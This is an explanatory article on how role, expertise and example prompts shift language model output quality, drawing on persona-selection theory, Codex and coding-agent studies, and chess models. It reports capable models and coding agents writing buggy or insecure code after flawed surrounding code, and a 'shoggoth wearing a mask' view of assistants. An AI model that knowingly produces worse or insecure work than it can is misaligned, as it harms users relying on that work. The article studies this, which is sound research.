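# Why role, expertise and step-by-step prompts change the quality of language model outputs

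## What a prompt does to a model trained to predict text

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The text so far is the model's context, and the part that people supply is the prompt. Users found early on that an answer can improve when the prompt casts the model as an expert, asks it to work step by step or includes a few careful examples, and that sloppy text before the question can make the answer worse. None of these additions contains the answer. The way developers make the models explains much of their effect.

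### From text prediction to assistants

Training starts with a stage called pre-training. Developers collect an enormous body of text (books, news articles, web forums, program code), give the model the opening of a passage, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. To make the model write, a program draws one word from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the prediction again. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature the most probable word nearly always wins, while at a temperature of one each word comes up in proportion to its probability. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference seldom matters.)

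Predicting text well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing that page requires a method for long multiplication, while continuing a forum discussion requires some model of the participants, their goals and how they write.

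Still, a model that predicts text well can be a poor guide to the truth. Pre-training is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to copy recorded actions. A system that clones a pilot's flying will also clone the pilot's bad landings. A language model learns from a vast number of writers of every level of skill, and training rewards it for copying each of them faithfully. If most people who write about a question get it wrong, the wrong answer is the better prediction. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that training pushes a model to be realistic, which means predicting people faithfully even where they are likely to be wrong.

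A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions like it. Developers can make a crude assistant out of a base model by formatting the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and letting the model write the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe an early prompt that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Developers then post-train the model, adjusting its weights again to make the assistant's lines more helpful and accurate, using example answers, ratings or rewards that a computer can check. The models in the products people use have been both pre-trained and post-trained. Most of these products also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company deploying the model puts before the user's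 first message.

Prompting and post-training can both give a model a character. Asking for an email "as a burnt out employee", an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changes the context but not the weights. Post-training can instead build a character into the weights, and the textbook cites evidence that a character trained this way is more robust than one requested in a prompt.

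### A mixture of authors

The text before a question affects how good a model's answer is because writers are consistent. Someone who garbles the first half of an explanation will probably garble the second. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and concludes that inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. The writer's skill is then a latent variable, meaning that the text never states it, but a model that estimates it from the context will predict the text better than one that does not.

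A formula makes the idea exact. Write z for a possible author, or kind of author. Then

p(answer | question, context) = Σ_z p(z | question, context) × p(answer | question, z)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, given the question and the rest of the context. The sign Σ_z means "add up over all authors z". The first factor on the right is the probability that author z is writing, given the question and the context. The second is the probability that this author would give this answer to the question. So the model's output is a weighted average of what different authors would write, and the context sets the weights. Narrowing predictions to fit the preceding text is called conditioning.

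Suppose that one author in five is an expert who gets a certain kind of question right 90% of the time, and that everyone else is right 50% of the time. A model that imitates them all in proportion, with no clue about who is writing, is right 58% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). Now suppose the question follows some text that an expert is eight times as likely to write as a non-expert. Out of every 100 authors, the 20 experts now have a combined weight of 160, against 80 for the other 80 authors. The experts' share rises to 160/240, or two thirds, which raises the model's accuracy to about 77% even though it has learned no new facts about the subject.

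| Context before the question | Expert's share | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the author | 20% | 58% |
| 8 times likelier from an expert | 67% | 77% |
| 64 times likelier from an expert | 94% | 88% |
| 8 times likelier from a non-expert | 3% | 51% |

Context of this kind cannot raise the score above 90%, because an average of 90% and 50% cannot exceed 90%. The gains also shrink as the expert's share grows. They depend on patterns in the training text, which nobody can determine from a prompt's wording alone. If amateurs on the internet claim to be experts as often as experts do, the claim is no evidence of expertise, but correct use of a technical term may be strong evidence.

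The example is simpler than any real model. It assumes a temperature of one, at which the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model can instead always choose the most probable answer, and some chess models that do this outplay the players whose games they learned from. The example also assumes that the model can perform as well as the expert it has selected. *R²A* (2026), a method for fitting personas to tasks, uses nearly the same formula but separates persona selection from persona realization. A model may choose the wrong persona, or choose the right one but perform it badly. For example, a base model that cannot do long multiplication will not multiply better when prompted to act as a professor. This distinction describes the model's behavior, and the network need not contain a separate part for each step.

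### Where the idea comes from

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) arrived at the formula from a different puzzle, which was how models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to their weights. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained it on lists like that, and in ordinary prose "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German".

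They answered that every document has a hidden theme, which they called a concept. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To continue documents well, a model must infer the concept, and it makes the same inference when the document is an odd list of examples. Their equation has the form given above, with the concept in place of the author. Each further example makes the wrong concepts less likely relative to the right one, and this effect compounds, so the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples are added. They proved that this happens if each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy.

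The proof rests on strong assumptions. The model must fit its training text exactly, and the text must come from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which a chain of unseen states produces the words. Small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on such artificial text did learn from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. But larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on extracting prior knowledge from language models, also cites evidence against a literal reading, a finding that the models violate the martingale property. A true Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of its data is irrelevant. Roughly, it means that the learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it receives data drawn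 from those predictions. The formula is best taken as a guide to the direction in which context pushes a model, and the percentages in the table as an illustration.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment in which a network trained to predict text learned to represent what kind of author wrote it. The text came from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. The network then produced articles that fell into the same three groups, in roughly equal parts. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth statement.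 When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first group of authors, 89% of what it wrote fitted their beliefs. The network could therefore write largely in line with one group's beliefs, even though it had no consistent set of beliefs overall.

Experiments on real text give similar but messier results. Andreas describes one in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to indicate, with 92% accuracy, whether the reviewer liked the product, and forcing that unit to one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints. The experiment closest to everyday prompting used TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed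 the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought carefully and meant to be truthful, and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the model must have been able to produce many true answers that it did not give by default. However, Andreas warns that models infer a writer's state of mind only partially and unreliably.

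*Simulators* appeared in the same year and gave the idea its widest scope. Janus describes the trained model as a simulator, something like a law of physics for text, and the characters and writers in its output as simulacra. A physical law can govern the motion of a chess master or a rock without being either. Similarly, a predictor can produce agents with any aims and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor doesn't tend to produce more competent agents, because it also gets better at predicting incompetent ones. Janus also objects to picturing the model as a fixed stock of authors from which the prompt selects. Because language can be combined in new ways, a prompt can describe a writer or a situation that never occurred in the training text, and the context keeps changing as the model writes. On this view, even the best author in the data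 doesn't set a strict ceiling. The formula can partly account for this if z ranges over possible authors as well as actual ones, but that makes the ceiling hard to locate.

### Assistants as selected personas

Everything so far concerns base models, and few people use those. Marks and colleagues extended the idea to finished assistants in February 2026 and called the result the persona selection model. They claimed no originality for its ingredients and credited Andreas and janus, among others. In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* has four parts:

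1. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about what an AI assistant might be like.
2. Post-training updates that distribution, with each training example as evidence. Guesses under which the assistant would have given the rewarded answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The outcome is still a distribution, so context at the time of use continues to shift which version of the assistant the model enacts.
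4. The traits of this character, "the Assistant", are a key determinant of how the product behaves.

The third part matters most for prompting. If it holds, post-training changes the starting weights in the formula but not the mechanism. That would also explain why some prompts become less effective. If post-training has already raised the expert's share in the earlier example from 20% to 95%, the model is right 88% of the time without the eightfold clue. Adding the clue then raises accuracy by less than two points, compared with 19 for the base model.

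Some of the evidence comes from language models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite work that found directions in this activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the context and further training all shift a model along these directions. Other researchers found an axis that separates the Assistant from other characters. The axis also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. *Story Imprinting (2026)* reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters they resemble after further training only on third-person stories. Most of the evidence Marks and colleagues list was known before they proposed their explanatory model, so it shows that the model fits past results but is weaker evidence that it can predict new ones.

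They were unsure how complete the account is, and set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, neutral and with no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop it. One of their own experiments counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, in the user's voice, that promised a harmless probability exercise if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while across many such messages its base model stayed near even odds. Text prediction alone gives no reason to favour heads. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) had earlier found that models post-trained on human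 ratings predict ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, even after retraining for prediction.

It is still unclear how much skill post-training creates. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy, so a network can certainly gain skill without a persona. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression was that the persona model had not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they thought it plausible that this would change.

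*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes the second possibility further. It is a reply mainly about whether personas could keep a future superintelligence safe, but it calls the theory incomplete even for current models. Its example is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In the simplest case, the model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes another, and picks the best after a few rounds. This loop has nothing to do with who is speaking. Heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to right answers, makes the proposing and picking more efficient and can take a model beyond anything in its pre-training text. The reply accepts that a persona may influence which answers the model proposes and which one it picks, so the remaining dispute is over how much the persona and the loop each contribute. On hard problems with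 checkable answers, the reply is probably right to emphasize the loop, because trying several answers and comparing them can help a model that is imitating a mediocre author as well as one imitating a good author.

### Three ways in which context can act

The critic's loop suggests that context can help without changing the author. The simple formula leaves this out because context affects only its first factor, the choice of author. Xie and colleagues use a version in which the prompt also appears in the second factor, where it can have this effect.

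A prompt can change the quality of the output by specifying the task and the standard. Even a skilled programmer cannot meet a requirement that nobody has mentioned, and asking for a summary that a ten-year-old could follow changes what counts as a good answer, whoever writes it. A prompt can also give the model room to compute. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, and Andreas points out that planning often needs a branching search with no fixed limit, which a network of fixed depth cannot in general carry out. If the model first writes intermediate results into its context, each new word can build on them. Janus likewise argued that a model of limited power needs space to solve a problem in several steps if it is to give true answers, and that if it answers too early, the rest of the text can become a defence of that answer.

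Selection, specification and computation would each produce a different pattern of results. If a prompt works by selecting an author to imitate, then a prompt that suggests a bad author should do harm, the gain should stop near the level of the best author the model can imitate, and it should fade once post-training has made the model competent by default. A clear specification should still help a model that already answers like an expert by default. Room for computation should help most on problems with many steps, and hardly at all when the answer is a single fact that the model has either learned or not.

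Everyday prompts combine the three routes. Professor Smith's prompt named a careful author, stated the goal of truthfulness and gave sample answers that met it, so it is unclear how much of the twenty-point gain came from naming the professor. Code, chess, game-playing agents, step-by-step prompts and expert roles make it possible to distinguish the routes, because each case depends on one route more than the others. Chess comes closest to isolating selection, because a rating placed before a list of moves identifies the player's strength but contains no advice on how to play.

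## Code models that write worse code after buggy code

Code is useful for testing whether a model imitates an author's skill, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this with Codex, a family of OpenAI models that began as GPT models and then trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Codex was close to a base model, and its training data contained plenty of poor code.

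The models ranged from about 12 million to 12 billion parameters (the network's weights). To score them, OpenAI wrote 164 short problems called HumanEval. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, describes in English what the function should do, and comes with about eight tests. A model solves a problem only if its code passes every test. With one attempt per problem and no examples, the 300-million-parameter model solved 13.2% of the problems and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%.

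### Three buggy functions before the question

For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, so that the code runs without an error message but can give wrong answers. One problem is to list the planets between two given planets. The buggy solution works only if the planet nearer the Sun is named first, and otherwise returns nothing. In another solution, one wrong letter makes the program sort the letters of a whole sentence instead of a single word.

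They then tested the models on 158 problems, using three versions of the prompt for each. One version placed three finished, correct functions before the problem, another placed three finished but buggy ones, and the third had no examples. None of the examples was a solution to the problem itself. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The temperature was low, at 0.2.

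The models wrote worse code after the buggy functions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code helped a little. They also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Selection predicts this pattern. If a careless programmer is three times as likely as a careful one to write each buggy function, three such functions multiply the odds that the author is careless by 27. Correct examples should have the opposite effect, and they did. They may also have helped by showing what a finished answer looks like, which is specification rather than selection. But the buggy examples showed that equally well, so the difference between the two prompts' results must come from the bugs.

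The gap may grow with model size because larger models are better at noticing subtle bugs, and so at inferring who wrote them. It could also grow because larger models solve more problems to begin with. If buggy examples made every model fail a fifth of the problems it would otherwise solve, a model that starts at 13.2% would lose 2.6 points, and one that starts at 28.8% would lose 5.8. A widening gap in percentage points therefore does not prove that larger models are more sensitive to buggy examples.

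### Being unable and not being led to

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment. By their definition, a system is misaligned if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of producing the better thing and of telling when the user wants it. A system that lacks the skill for a task is incompetent instead. They count a model as capable if a better prompt, a little further training or direct edits to the network can bring the skill out, provided that the method draws on what the model already has.

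The experiment supports the first condition well. Given the same problem, the same model wrote better code after correct examples, even though they did not contain the solution. The second condition rests on the assumption that a little training would be enough for the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

A model that cannot write a correct function needs more training or more capacity. If it can write one but produces worse code because of the context, it needs a different prompt or training objective, and making it larger may not help. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data and larger models.

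Another possible explanation is that the buggy examples are so unlike the training data that the model is actually unable to write good code after them. The researchers took this possibility seriously but thought it unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had designed the bugs to resemble common mistakes.

Their answer is plausible but incomplete. An off-by-one error is common, but three neatly described functions in a row, each with one planted error, may be rare. The experiment had no prompts with odd but correct code, which would have measured the effect of strangeness alone. The trend with model size is also inconclusive. If larger models cope better with strange input, a widening gap would count against the rival explanation, but the gap in points can also widen for the reason given above. The types of mistake would be better evidence. A model that imitates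 a careless programmer should write plausible functions with small errors, whereas a model thrown off by strange input should write more code that makes no sense.

### When better prediction means worse help

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It also reviews older results and classes the Codex experiment as "unwanted imitation". In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs. A model that predicts those bugs is therefore doing its training task better, even though its user wants working code.

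The Codex case is milder than the contest's winning entries. Larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, so a programmer with buggy files was better off with a larger model. But the gap between performance after clean examples and after buggy ones was wider for larger models.

The clearest case of unwanted imitation among the contest's winners was a logic puzzle. Models were told that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that he has no dog, and were asked whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get such questions wrong. Small models scored near 100%, though perhaps only because they favoured the word "yes", which was always the right answer. Most large models scored near 0%, but GPT-4 was almost always right. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such trends can reverse with scale, and that it is hard to predict whether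 they will when the cause is unwanted imitation, so any forecast drawn from the Codex curve is weaker.

### Finishing a function that already contains the bug

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a large drop in performance that is easy to confuse with the Codex result. In this test, the bug is inside the function that the model has to finish. The researchers took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator (changing a plus to a minus, for instance), cut the function off somewhere after the change and had a model write the rest. They made 1,896 such problems. They also built a more realistic set from programming contests, pairing a rejected submission with the same person's later, accepted one. The main comparison used four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters.

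| What the model received | HumanEval, one reversed operator | Contest programs, real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 41–55% solved | 24–38% solved |
| No first part of a solution | 4–9% | 3–9% |
| First part with a bug | 0.5–3% | 1–4% |

The models did worse with a buggy start than with no start, because they could only add to the code they were given. Even an expert who can't edit the earlier lines will sometimes have no sensible way to finish the program. When Dinh and colleagues let a separate repair model correct the completed HumanEval programs, the scores recovered to about 23–25%.

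They also inspected one model's failures by hand. In 90% of them, the model had not reacted to the bug at all, and its usual continuations were the same as for the correct code. A model imitating a careless author would write differently after the bug, but this one carried on as if the plus sign were still there. Dinh and colleagues describe the problem as insensitivity. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) found a similar problem in four newer models, which often copied bugs into their output when they adapted existing code to a new setting.

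So the fall from 41–55% to 0.5–3% is not evidence that models imitate an author's quality. The Codex experiment can provide such evidence because the model wrote a new function that did not build on the buggy ones, so any drop in performance had to come from a change in what it wrote.

### Taking the bad code out of the training data

If models imitate poor code because they learned from it, removing it from their training data should help, as Chen and colleagues suggested. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 4.4 million Python functions from a public collection. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, checked the functions against 686 rules about security, maintainability and other matters. It flagged 4.98% of them as low quality and found syntax errors in another 0.84%.

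They then further trained two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a small code model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on all the functions and the other on only the clean ones. Each copy generated code for the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's output and 2.16% of the second's. Their HumanEval scores were nearly equal, at 51% and 50%.

The first copy thus wrote flawed functions at about the same rate as it had read them, as one would expect from behaviour cloning. Yet cleaning the data did not make the model better at solving problems. One reason may be that the scanner detects recognizable habits, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding, and most wrong programs contain no such pattern. Only about 6% of the flagged training functions had problems that Semgrep classes as correctness errors. Improta and colleagues used the same scanner to clean the data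 and grade the output, so their result shows that the model stopped writing the patterns the scanner could detect.

Some of the flaws did not come from imitation. The first copy often left the parentheses off a function call or wrote an "if" statement whose two branches did the same thing. Both mistakes were rare in the human code.

How often a bug appears in the training data only partly explains why models reproduce it. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared known bugs with their fixes and found that models reproduced the bugs more often, although their training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. The bias was strongest for bugs whose fixes were absent from the data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, lists a similar result for Copilot. In C and C++ code where people had once introduced a vulnerability, Copilot repeated the vulnerability about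 33% of the time and wrote the fix about 25% of the time. Bugs may get past human programmers because they look like ordinary code, which a text predictor is more likely to produce.

### Coding assistants and agents in 2025 and 2026

Today's coding tools run on post-trained models, and two recent studies tested whether flawed code in the surroundings still affects what they write.

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor, each running two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers cut a defective passage out of each of 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the program, and had the assistant fill in the missing code. Without the comment, between 394 and 589 of the 1,000 completions contained the original defect, depending on the tool and model. The comment raised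 these counts by 21–25% on average, and by 58% in the worst arrangement.

This study also tested comments made of random, harmless code, a control that the Codex experiment lacked. These produced fewer defects than comments containing defective code. In Copilot, harmless comments placed above the gap led to about as many defects as no comment. In the other arrangements they often changed the number of defects, so the strangeness of a comment has some effect, but it cannot explain the full increase. Telling the assistant not to refer to the comment removed at most 22% of the defects.

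However, the comment held a flawed solution to the very task at hand. An assistant could pick up the defect by using the comment as a template, without any estimate of how good the programmer was. (It did not need the whole template. With the second half of the comment deleted, the average increase was still 10–32%.)

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They studied agents, which explore a project's files, edit them and run commands by themselves. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both recent when the study appeared in November 2026. In one experiment, each agent had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project where the original code had once had a memory-safety vulnerability. The only difference between versions of the task was whether similar code elsewhere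 in the project contained the necessary safety check. An answer counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the vulnerability did not crash it.

All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points.

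These results fit the Codex paper's definition of misalignment better than that paper's own results did. The agents were able to write the secure version, since they did so when the surrounding code was secure. When asked afterwards whether their vulnerable code contained bugs, three of the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 70% of cases on average. The reminder about security also leaves little doubt about what the user wanted. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% when the surrounding code was secure but only 68% when it was insecure.

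A second experiment gives the best evidence on whether the agents were imitating a careless author. Agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones that it did not depend on. When these neighbours had kinds of weakness that the new application could also have, the rate of correct and secure programs was 3.4 points lower on average than with no neighbours. Secure neighbours raised the rate by 4.4 points. Neighbours with weaknesses that could not arise in the new application made only small and inconsistent differences, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style.

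If the agents had formed a general estimate of the author's skill, as chess models do from a player's moves, quality should have fallen in both cases. They seem instead to have mostly copied particular patterns. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the vulnerable C and C++ code as they did, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project about three quarters of the time. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment. Copying can also be reasonable, because a programmer who sees that similar functions throughout a project omit a check may suppose that another part of the program performs it. In the terms used earlier, the surrounding code then acts more as a mistaken specification of good code for this project than as a way of selecting an author.

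Surrounding code therefore still has a large influence after post-training when it closely resembles what the agent has to write. Post-training may have removed much of the broader effect seen in Codex, where bugs in unrelated functions lowered the quality of new ones. The comparison is loose because Sun and colleagues' insecure neighbouring code worked correctly apart from its security flaws, which makes it weaker evidence of a careless author than three functions that return wrong answers. They also did not run the same tasks on a base model, so they cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effects of greater model size and agents' freedom to explore and test. Warning agents against copying bugs did little to help them separate good patterns from bad. In the web experiment, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure code, compared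 with the instruction to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate review after the code is written, since the agents could often find the bug when asked.

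## Chess models that play to the strength of the player they imitate

The coding agents seem mostly to have copied patterns from nearby code. Copying is a less likely explanation in chess, because the position changes with every move and an earlier mistake seldom serves as a template for the next one.

Chess players also have a numerical measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), ratings normally run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, and a rating of 2500 is higher than 99.6% of those on the website Lichess. Chess engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human, can measure the quality of a single move by estimating how much it raises or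 lowers a player's chance of winning.

### Estimating a player's strength from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the records of 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the next character in lists of moves ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on), without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not repeating games from its training data, since each game in a sample of 100 that it played had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

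Karvonen used a linear probe to test whether the model had learned to estimate the players' strength. Each layer of this network passes on its state as a list of 512 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and gives an answer based on the total. The researcher fits the weights on games with known answers, then tests the probe on new games. A weighted sum is too simple to judge chess, so if the probe succeeds, the network's state must already contain the information in an accessible form.

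The probe used the network's state between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Training accounts for the difference of 21 percentage points.

However, a network may not use everything that a probe can read. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, show this in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 80 layers. The model discussed research plans with partners who wrote like anything from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. A probe could best identify the partner's level at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. Yet when they altered the state at layer 8 to match a partner of a different level, the network's last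 layer barely changed. The same kind of change at layer 36 had 86% of its full effect. They used one model and only 28 conversations, so the layer numbers may not hold elsewhere, but the result shows why a probe's findings need a second experiment that changes the network's state.

### Adding a "high skill" vector

Karvonen ran such an experiment. The network's average state over 2,000 games by weak players, subtracted from its average state over 2,000 games by strong players, gives a list of 512 numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. This is the skill vector, v. While the model played, Karvonen added a multiple of it to the network's state x at several layers:

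x′ = x + αv

α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes towards weak play. The record of the game in the model's context stays the same. The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with draws counted as half a win.

| Start of the game | Model | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
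|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Normal | 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| After 20 random moves | 16 layers | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 8 layers | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Almost any disturbance would make a chess model play worse, so the gains are more informative than the losses. The largest gain came in games that opened with 20 random moves, where adding the vector raised the bigger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that such a game looks like one between weak players, so the model predicts more weak play. Consistent with this, the rating probe classed 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If so, adding the vector would correct the model's estimate of how strong the players are.

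In games from the normal start, the record contains no signs of a weak player, so the vector has less to correct. Karvonen also points out that the average rating in the training games was 1690, higher than the model's own level. The model was therefore already playing about as well as it could.

The explanation probably covers only part of the drop. Random openings lowered the larger model's score by 52.9 points, and adding the vector restored 26.5, or half. Some of the other half may be a real lack of ability, since positions that arise from random moves look unlike those in human games and may be harder for a small network. The figure of 99.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because the probe had only two possible outputs, both learned from human games, and every random game had to be assigned to one of them. Karvonen reported the best of several settings for the vector, which matters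 little for a gain of 26 points but casts some doubt on the gain of 2.7. Even so, the vector contains no information about any particular position, so if adding it more than doubles the score, much of the missing skill must already have been in the network.

Vectors of this kind are less reliable in models of ordinary language. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but that the effect varied widely between samples and often went in the opposite direction.

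### Giving the model a rating

Karvonen's model had to infer how strong the players were, whereas Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, receives the players' ratings along with the position. It sorts ratings into eleven bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and is trained to predict the moves that players in each band actually make, including their mistakes. The remaining question is how one network with fixed weights can play both well and badly.

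*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared two explanations for why the network plays worse at a low rating. Its internal state might contain less information about the position, such as whether a knight is under attack. Or its internal state might represent the attack just as clearly, but the network chooses a move that doesn't respond to it.

To find positions where the rating makes a clear difference, they first ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all eleven ratings. They kept those where its move changed from a worse one to Stockfish's best move as the rating rose, and never changed back. The move at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder, one that cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. About 1.15 million positions met both conditions.

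Next they trained probes for 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, which they call concepts. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and the safety of the king. The probes were right about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the eleven ratings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on the network's state at the lowest. The facts a strong player would act on were therefore still readable from the network's state when Maia-2 played like a novice.

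Jiao and colleagues tested whether the network's state at low ratings could support better moves. They froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final state into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They then retrained a separate copy of this layer on the best moves for each of the 71 concepts that had enough positions. In another experiment, they left the output layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, using randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows the share of new positions in which the model picked the best move.

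| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layer nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings. When Jiao and colleagues trained it only on the network's states at the highest rating, it did almost as well, scoring 80.0% in the lowest band. A mapping from states to moves that works when the network imitates an expert therefore also works when it imitates a novice. They conclude that the rating affects how the network uses its knowledge much more than whether it has that knowledge. If so, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

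### How much the Maia-2 experiments can prove

The choice of positions makes a high recovery rate more likely, because Maia-2 solves every one of them at high ratings. This is a sensible way to study the effect of the rating, but the 82.8% rate can't be generalized to all of Maia-2's mistakes. When the network gets a position wrong at every rating, it may lack the knowledge to solve it.

Maia-2's design also makes the probe result less surprising. Its encoder converts the board into features without seeing the rating. The rating then affects how later layers combine these features, but those layers also pass on the original features. All 172 concepts are facts that a program can read off the current board, so the encoder could have worked out many of them before the rating had any influence. In that case, the probes would be almost guaranteed to do well at every rating. A fairer test of lost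 knowledge would use concepts that depend on calculating several moves ahead, which Jiao and colleagues leave for later work.

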